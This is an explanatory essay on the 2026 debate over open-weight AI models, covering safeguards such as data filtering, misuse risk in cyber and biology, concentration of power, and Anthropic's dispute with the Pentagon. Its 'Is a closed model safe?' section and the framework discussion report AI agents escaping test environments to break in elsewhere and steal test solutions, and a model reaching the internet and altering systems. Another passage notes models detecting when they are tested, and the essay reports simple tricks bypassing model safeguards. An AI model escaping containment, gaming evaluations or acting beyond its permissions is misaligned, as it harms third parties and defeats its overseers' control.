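Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, though Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Distillation could explain part of the difference, but so could better training methods that had spread in the meantime. Nobody outside these companies can yet say how many months distillation has cut from the gap.

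How much followers depend on copying the leaders' answers matters for proposals to slow AI down. A pause at the frontier would slow followers too if they depend heavily on copying, but they would continue at nearly the same speed if they depend mainly on their own research.

### Safeguards that might survive release

Since a developer can't monitor or fix copies of a model after publishing its weights, it has to do nearly all its safety work beforehand. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests is a poor safeguard because the model still has the dangerous ability, and anyone who removes the refusals can use that ability.

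Researchers have tried to keep the ability out of the weights by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then trained the models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times as much as safeguards added at the end of training could withstand, and the filtering caused no measurable loss of ability in other subjects.

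The researchers also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. K3 is about 400 times as large as the models they tested, and a much larger model might infer some of the removed information from what remained.

Moonshot applied this idea to a leading open-weight model when it removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro. Hacking is a harder case than biology because breaking into computers takes many of the same skills as writing or repairing software, and Moonshot was advertising K3.1 Pro as a rival to the top American models at coding. Filtering is unlikely to remove one skill completely and leave the other untouched. The claim that the removal made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking comes from Moonshot itself.

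Filtering also fails when dangerous text slips past the filter. Modular training tries to solve this by steering what a model learns about a dangerous subject into a separate set of parameters, which the developer can delete before release. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues did this with biology in a small model trained on Wikipedia. Their method worked better than filtering when some of the text was mislabeled. Further training did eventually restore the lost knowledge, but it took seven times as many steps as it did with an older method that makes a finished model "unlearn" a subject. These results are encouraging, though they come from small models.

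If the method works at full size, a company could keep the complete model for vetted biologists and publish the reduced one. In his July statement, Amodei called recent research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio promising.

The older approaches, unlearning and building models to resist tampering, look weaker. Özcan and colleagues report critics' findings that these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against a determined attacker, but still think it is too early to dismiss them.

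A developer can also test how dangerous its model would be if its safeguards failed. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, for extra safety tests. It fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI concluded that even this version was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, and released the model. Hundreds of versions without safeguards later appeared, as OpenAI had assumed in its test.

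This is a better test of an open-weight model than measuring how often it refuses. But because it compares the model with existing ones, each new release by anyone makes the next easier to justify. OpenAI also ran the test under its own rules and made the decision alone. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

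Moonshot sold K3 as a service for eleven days before publishing its weights, so outsiders had time to test the model while it could still be withdrawn. UK AISI and CAISI examined its hacking skills in that period. That is a short time for such work, and neither body had the power to stop the release.

### Why companies publish or withhold

Moonshot says it released K3 openly to speed up the spread of advanced AI and to promote research, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It also has commercial reasons. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT cites a Reuters report that Moonshot wants up to 30% of the revenue from some companies that resell K3. Those companies pay for the AI chips, so Moonshot can earn money where it has no computers of its own. This is especially useful to a Chinese developer that can't easily buy enough chips.

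Outsiders also improve the product for free. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that Moonshot published code for running K3's unusual design, an independent programmer made it faster on H100s, and vLLM's developers tested and adopted the changes within a day. Another company trained a small helper model that made K3 about three times as fast for a single user.

Meta used to have a business reason to release its models' weights. In 2024 Zuckerberg explained that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost OpenAI. Free models could also keep Meta from depending on a rival's technology. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it was only 71 days behind the best closed models. But Llama 4 disappointed people in 2025, and that July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

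In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark only as a service. The model scored close to the leading closed models of the time on Epoch AI's index. Safety may have been part of the reason, but a company that has spent heavily to get back to the frontier also has more to lose by giving the result away. Zuckerberg controls Meta's shareholder votes, so outsiders who had built on Llama had no way to contest the change.

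OpenAI published gpt-oss after Altman said the company was on the wrong side of history about open models, but the model was much weaker than OpenAI's best. The larger version of gpt-oss scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later and kept closed, scored 150. A company that releases a weaker model can win goodwill and keep programmers away from Chinese models without undercutting the product it sells.

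Chinese developers also withhold some models. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service. Replying to an open letter in favour of open weights, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. Anthropic still keeps Claude closed, which protects its revenue as well as the public.

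These motives can change quickly. Mozilla reports that a major American developer returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. Lambert expects Chinese open-weight developers to be the first to have trouble raising money, and expects this to affect their models three to nine months later. If these developers stopped publishing weights, people could keep using the copies they had, but those copies would fall further behind the frontier each month.

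## The argument over open release: concentrated power against misuse

A developer can stop publishing weights at any time, but a government may also try to stop people from using weights that are already public. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Americans' use of Chinese open models, to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead in AI. Kimi K3 had made both concerns more pressing.

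On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter against such restrictions, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signers, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign. By 3 August Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signers, including Amazon and SpaceX.

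### Six claims for open weights

Three of the signers' claims are mainly about business. Open weights widen access, because a start-up or university can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They strengthen competition among model developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. They also give customers control over their data and how a model works, so no single provider can lock them in.

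There is good evidence for all three. Britain's AI Security Institute ran models through a simulated attack on a corporate network. A long run cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far through the attack, but plenty of customers will accept a weaker model at a seventieth of the cost of Claude. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Frank gives the example of Lindy, an AI assistant whose makers replaced Claude Sonnet with a cheaper DeepSeek model.

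The signers' fourth claim is that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. That summer, export controls had just forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks, Axios reports. A business with its own copy of an open-weight model would have been able to keep working.

The last two claims are about safety. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks. And if many outsiders can examine a model, they will find more of its faults and develop better safeguards. The signers compare open models with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and can be inspected and repaired by many people.

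Open-weight models are only partly comparable to open-source software. Nobody can read trillions of weights to see what a model does, as a programmer can with source code. When someone finds a bug in open-source software, its maintainers can also send every user a fix, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make people update their copies. Access to weights still helps outside researchers a good deal, and AISI says some of its own safety research requires it.

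The letter's signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of a published model and modified versions are hard to trace, but they think prohibition is the wrong response. They don't promise to publish anything, which made the letter easy for Google and OpenAI to sign while keeping their best models closed.

### What Amodei disputes

Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He also opposed banning American companies from using them. He argued that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would mostly protect companies like his from competition.

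His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could do this without publishing the model, so he thought restricting chip sales to China would help more than restricting open weights. To prevent misuse, he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thought even China might take part, because a biological attack would endanger it too.

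Amodei rejected the claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. The signers had made weaker claims. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that defenders need good models, which could be true even if attackers gained more from broad access.

| Question | The letter's signers | Amodei | What would settle it |
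|---|---|---|---|
| Should the US ban open weights? | No | No | They agree |
| Do open weights widen access and customers' control? | Yes | Yes | They agree |
| Does broad access favour defenders? | It strengthens defence | Perhaps the opposite, especially in biology | Tests of models, and records of real attacks |
| Does openness lead to better safeguards? | Probably | Not necessarily | Comparing safeguards on open and closed models |
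| What should happen before a release? | Protections should follow "real and demonstrated harms" | Mandatory tests | Partly evidence, partly how much risk people will accept |

The last row matters most because if a developer has published the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall it once harm has been demonstrated. But mandatory tests could amount to a ban on open release of the most capable models. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a tester would have to judge it without them, and a model with dangerous abilities might never pass. Frank, a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center, warns that a licensing regime would effectively close all models. That goes too far for a rule that exempts weaker models, but it could well be true of frontier models. Amodei wants to use test results to decide whether those models can be released openly.

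### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm the release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, so releasing a dangerous model can add little risk.

As an invented example, suppose *N* groups attempt a cyberattack each month, and a share *a* of them already have help as good as the new model. For the rest, the model raises the chance of success by *p*. Defenders have already fixed a share *d* of the weaknesses it could exploit. The release then adds *N*(1 − *a*)*p*(1 − *d*) successful attacks a month. With 1,000 groups, the result varies a lot:

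| Model released | *a* | *p* | *d* | Extra successful attacks a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 1% | 0% | 8 |
| Strong model, defenders unprepared | 20% | 10% | 0% | 80 |
| Strong model, defenders well prepared | 20% | 10% | 80% | 16 |
| Strong model, equal model already public | 95% | 10% | 0% | 5 |

The same strong model adds 80 attacks in one setting and 5 in another, so measuring the model alone can't settle the question. Timing also matters, because a release isn't responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. If a rival would have published an equal model two months later, the release in the second row is responsible for about 160 extra attacks.

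The release also changes *d*, since defenders can use the model to find and fix weaknesses. Open release is good for security if defenders fix weaknesses faster than attackers find and exploit them.

The hardest number to estimate is *a*. OpenAI faced this problem when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks before publishing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the altered model did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on tests of dangerous abilities. The release added nothing by that comparison, but it might have slightly raised biological capabilities compared with other open-weight models. The second comparison is a better guide to what attackers could freely use, because misusing o3 meant getting past its safeguards and avoiding OpenAI's notice.

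Most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Frontier models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes pre-release results less reliable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as an unanswered question.

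### A cyber case: GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026, is the best test of this argument so far. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai announced the model first and held back its weights for safety testing before publishing them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners had access at first.

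Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and found that it could build a complete attack on a software flaw without human help, as Mythos Preview can (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

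Attackers could already use closed models, but with more difficulty. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own, so an outside check is useful. The nonprofit SaferAI tested the earlier GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

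Closed services also keep records of how their models are used. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers had held back from using the best models for fear of exposing their methods and targets, and that GLM-5.2 freed them from this worry. But in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organisations, according to BISI's *Anthropic AI cyberattacks*. Closure didn't deter the group, but it let Anthropic detect the operation and tell the public. If the group had run an open model on its own servers, no AI company would have had logs of its activity.

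Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models were public. This weakens the claim that defenders need open weights, since these partners got a stronger model earlier through a closed programme. But Anthropic chose the partners, and a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, or a hospital abroad, may have to wait for an open model. Safeguards can also hinder defenders, because a request to analyse an attack looks much like a request to carry one out. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for its own defence, according to The Next Web.

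Attackers can also exploit a flaw after defenders have fixed it but before the fix reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied this "patch gap", the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. They gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered. With about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws and built an attack that could read a visitor's files as soon as a web page loaded. The attack worked on six recent versions of Firefox.

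They also have a great deal to fix. Microsoft's November update dealt with 1,252 vulnerabilities, and security teams had to weigh each fix against the risk of breaking other software (Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026)). Small teams with little money maintain much of the software the internet runs on. In *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, Thompson (2026) partly blames that month's run of outages on companies rushing out fixes.

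Early in the autumn, the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that if Mythos had been open-weight in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence of change. A burst of serious vulnerabilities and hacks followed, which some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view that open models speed up existing trouble more than they create a new kind, but he admitted that he was nervous and that "fine" might be the wrong word. He also pointed out that an attack like the one on Firefox needs several more steps, such as getting victims to visit the page.

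Lambert's publication, Interconnects, signed the open-weights letter, so his doubts carry some weight. But Black October doesn't prove him wrong. Defenders using closed models may have found many of the vulnerabilities, and nobody has shown what share of the attacks depended on open weights. The evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 added real risk, mostly for organisations that are slow to update, but has not caused the disaster some people predicted from such a model.

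### A biological case

The same three questions give a more worrying answer in biology, though with much weaker evidence.

AI models know a lot about biology. In April 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, examined early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models beat every human expert score on its written tests, and their results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. SaferAI later found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 on biological tasks and refused none of the tasks that could be used for either research or harm.

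The misuse risk of open release depends on how much it adds to what a malicious person could already do. Frank argues that it adds little. Making a biological weapon takes practical skill, a laboratory, equipment and materials. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and closed models can give much of the same written help as open ones. Frank therefore wants Congress to strengthen these physical controls and leave open models alone.

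Stronger controls are a good idea whatever one thinks of open weights. But Frank's assumption that practical skill will stay scarce is weaker. A good enough model might coach a beginner through problems that used to require an experienced colleague. Written tests can't show whether a model does this, but trials comparing people working with and without one could. The claim about closed models also depends on which model someone uses. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio tested 52 open and closed models on requests they should refuse, and the results differed by more than 90 percentage points between the most and least cautious.

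Biology differs most from software in how long defence takes. A company can sometimes repair a program within days, but Amodei estimates that defending a population against a new pandemic virus would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. He fears that future models might help people make such viruses quickly from widely available materials. If so, giving everyone the same model would help attackers far more than defenders, who would still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

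The number of attackers is also less important here. If a release raised the yearly chance of an attack that killed ten million people by only 1 in 10,000, the expected toll would be 1,000 additional deaths a year. No one has a reliable estimate of that chance. Frank and Amodei disagree about facts that nobody has yet measured well, but erring toward Frank's view could do far more harm than erring toward Amodei's, which would delay useful research. That is a good reason to test a model's biological abilities before publishing its weights, even for people who expect most models to pass.

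### Does open release spread power?

The other half of the argument is about who controls frontier AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski complains that a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier and which research they may do. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers when users seemed to be training competing systems, and objects that the company had "assumed the decision was theirs to make". Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it.

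Open weights would have solved that problem. When users run a model on their own computers, nobody else can secretly weaken it or cut them off because of a policy or a government order. This gives companies and countries that depend on AI considerably more power.

The gain is much smaller for building the next model. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars, well above the hundreds of millions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Very few organisations can afford either. Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open-source software runs on contributed labour, whereas somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity behind an open model. If open developers also rely on distillation, they are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

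Training an existing model further costs less than training one from scratch. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). It had released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, so another company with enough skill and computing power could have tried the same thing. Open weights let more organisations compete by building on existing models, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5.

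Running costs also make the spread of power uneven. SecureWorld's *Alert* gives GLM-5.2's size as 744 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 744 gigabytes, so the model fits on one server with eight H200s, which many universities could afford. But an organisation with a thousand such servers can run a thousand times as many agents with the same weights. If AI agents do most of the work in science, business or hacking, whoever owns the most computers will still have the most power.

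Open release can also create new dependence. Chinese developers dominate open-weight models, and Artzi thinks Chinese industrial policy probably helps explain their rise, though outsiders can't easily tell how independent these companies are. An American start-up that builds on Moonshot's Kimi is free of Anthropic's decisions, but it needs Moonshot to keep releasing open models to stay near the frontier.

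People who worry mainly about three or four companies building superintelligence in private therefore can't expect open models several months behind to prevent it.

### Is a closed model safe?

The letter's signers write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They give no examples, but some occurred in 2026.

Closed models have also been involved in attacks. In the clearest case, OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's testing environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal test solutions (CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*). *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes others, including an attempt by OpenAI agents to upload malicious software to a public code repository. Keeping the weights private did not prevent these attacks, because the company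 itself was running the agents.

Anthropic itself thinks a determined state might manage to steal the weights of Mythos 5. This would be worse than open release in that the thief would have the model and most defenders wouldn't, but better in that the state would have strong reasons to keep it from criminals and rivals.

The safety of a closed model depends on the people who control it and the institutions that can stop them. Insiders can misuse a model without stealing it, because companies keep versions without safeguards for testing. Amodei's own greatest fear is a closed model built in secret and handed to an army and a security ministry.

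Closed models still have one advantage. After the break-in, Hugging Face knew that OpenAI was responsible and could ask it for compensation. Artzi compares a closed model to a pistol in a locked cabinet and an open one to a pistol left on the table. Someone may break into the cabinet, but the lock still prevents a lot of accidents.

### Who profits from which answer

Nearly everyone in this debate has money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Forlini notes that some of its biggest customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, want to design their own chips, so Nvidia has good reason to want many smaller customers. Artzi adds that smaller customers would be too weak to develop their own. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon can rent out computers for any model. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, told Forlini that it would welcome the pressure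 on prices.

OpenAI's motive is less obvious, since it sells closed models. Forlini suggests that it was more worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. OpenAI had recently worked "very closely" with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic has the most to lose from good free models. Its customers pay premium prices, and investors valued the company at $965 billion in May. It could also afford mandatory tests more easily than a small competitor could, though Amodei's exemption for weaker models would reduce that advantage.

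A financial motive doesn't make an argument wrong. A hospital that runs its own model keeps its patients' records private, even if Nvidia profits from the chips. GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak even though Anthropic profits from the publicity, and anyone with the weights can repeat the tests. Motive matters more for claims that outsiders can't check, such as a closed company's account of how well its own monitoring works. It also affects how much can be inferred from a list of signatures. Frank takes the industry's support for open models to mean that almost nobody outside Anthropic and a few think tanks believes in the risks, but the companies that signed the letter had just called those risks real.

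### Critics of the two camps

Some researchers think that control by a few closed companies and unrestricted release are both bad options. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, accept the fears about both concentrated power and misuse. They doubt that a powerful open model could satisfy regulators while nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on it. Weaker open models would avoid that problem but leave the most important knowledge inside the same companies.

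Asawa and Gonzalez are particularly concerned that policymakers have to learn about frontier AI from the companies they are supposed to regulate. Outside evaluators help, but the companies still decide who gets access, what they may study and how much they can publish. Asawa and Gonzalez want well-funded public-interest institutions with the expertise to work at the frontier. These institutions could share knowledge without always releasing weights. They compare this to medicine, where the company that develops a drug isn't the only one that judges whether it is safe.

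Konwinski calls for something similar, a "research commons" with its own computers and access to the best models. He co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the open-weights letter, but he rejects "openness at all costs". He concedes that even a well-resourced commons would not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories. Its researchers might find methods the companies had overlooked, but they would probably still need a company's permission to study the most capable models, unless a government required the company to give them access.

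## The claim that elected governments should decide

A government might have to make companies open their best models to Konwinski's research commons. Many people want governments to go further and decide how companies train and release those models. Frontier AI affects almost everyone, and the people it affects did not choose who is in charge of it. Amodei answers to directors and shareholders, a researcher at OpenAI answers to a manager, and someone who downloads Kimi K3 may answer to nobody. Voters can remove a president or legislator who handles AI badly, but they can't remove any of these people.

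Unlike executives, employees or people who download open models, a government can also impose the same limit on every company in its territory, so a company that slows down doesn't fall behind domestic rivals.

This argument is about who has the right to decide, and governments could still decide badly. They can be slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026. Governments can also be captured by the industry they regulate. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a source close to the Trump administration who describes leading AI companies or their allies lobbying for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Nvidia, which wants the opposite, had staff in the White House meetings on testing, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework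 under wraps* (Axios, 2026).

Governments can abuse AI too, and they have police and armies to do it with. Each one also governs only its own territory. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and a Kenyan has no more say over a decision made in Washington than over one made at Anthropic. The US government also can't give orders to Moonshot, a Chinese AI company.

It also matters which part of a government decides. Most of Washington's decisions about frontier AI in 2026 came from the president and his appointees. According to Enterprise DNA, a House bill to replace state rules with federal ones stalled.

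### The two uses Anthropic refused

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, the terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

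That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people, and AI could assemble them into a profile of each person.

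On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits, which would mean treating as essential a company he had also threatened to label a danger to national security.

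Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

### Should a supplier limit lawful public uses?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and wrote that the president and the American people would decide, "not unelected tech executives". This is the simplest form of the democratic objection. Soldiers take orders from an elected president under laws Congress passed, and an aircraft maker doesn't choose which missions its planes fly. If a supplier can forbid something those laws allow, its executives have changed defence policy in a way voters can't reverse.

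The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. That would work poorly during a battle.

Amodei replied that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was deciding only what it would sell, as other businesses do. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors, so it is hard to describe the refusal as a veto. The government would have a much stronger case if one company had the only adequate model, or if all the leading companies refused together, as the employees who wrote to Google's and OpenAI's leaders had hoped.

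An "all lawful uses" standard also protects people less than it seems to, because it works only where a legislature has already written a suitable law. Amodei's point about surveillance was that Congress hadn't. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reports that defence officials said they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or swiftly deploying autonomous weapons. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted them little for now, and the two sides were mainly fighting over who could set limits.

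Anthropic had an unlikely supporter on weapons in Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven. He wrote that no language model in its current form belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026)).

Other companies took the Pentagon's business, as they had when Google left Project Maven. Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" by the February deadline. Altman looked for a compromise in which OpenAI would keep its models in the cloud, where they couldn't run on board a weapon, and have researchers with security clearances monitor how the military used them. OpenAI and Google signed deals. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater".

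### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on sensitive military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Suspended the measures on 26 March | Declined to suspend the designation on 8 April |
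| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |

Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond before imposing the penalties. The Pentagon's whole rationale was a four-page memo, much of which was based on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. But once a model was on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

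The Washington court thought Hegseth's fears were reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and within its contract (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

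Lin's account of the motives is more convincing. People rarely say they are very close to a deal with someone they suspect of sabotage, and the government went on discussing sensitive work involving Anthropic's Mythos model. Katsas's worry about future models is still legitimate, because a customer can't check everything a model will do and has to trust whoever trained it. But this applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

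For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on its use by other agencies and Hegseth's order barring contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, arguing that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

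### Orders, agreements and requests

Washington has also influenced which models companies release and to whom, sometimes without using any legal power.

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that told officials to design a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Under the framework, a developer may give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model, and may work with officials to choose those partners. According to BGR Group (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Ropes & Gray (2026) cites a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing of new models.

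Ten days later the Commerce Department used a compulsory power, requiring Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans (Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department lifted the controls at the end of June after weeks of negotiation. While they were in force, OpenAI announced that it would limit new models to trusted partners at the government's request.

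In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the administration had begun deciding which organisations could have early access. One said future releases to partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied this and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be accurate in a sense, because a company may be legally free to refuse a request but afraid to do so after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

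| Measure | Kind | What a company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Law | Legal penalties, though it can challenge the order in court |
| California's and New York's frontier AI laws | Law | Fines or other enforcement by the state |
| Federal testing before release | Voluntary agreement | Nothing, formally |
| Request to limit OpenAI's new models | Informal pressure | Unstated |
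| Reported approval of early-access partners | Disputed | Unclear |

These differences matter for democratic control. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's designation in court because it was a formal decision, and the judge could make the government give its reasons. A company that yields to government pressure over the phone has no formal decision to challenge, and voters may never hear about it.

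The testing framework raises a similar problem. Officials showed it to companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it, so only the companies invited to take part would know the details (Forlini (2026)). It covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but left out open-weight ones. Officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*).

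MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because companies that don't cooperate face the threat of export controls. He accepts the case for reviewing models but thinks exempting open-weight models makes no sense. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would have exempted it from the framework as officials presented it in August. The exemption treated models with published weights as less in need of testing, even though nobody can withdraw the weights once they are published.

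### What Washington can do about Chinese weights

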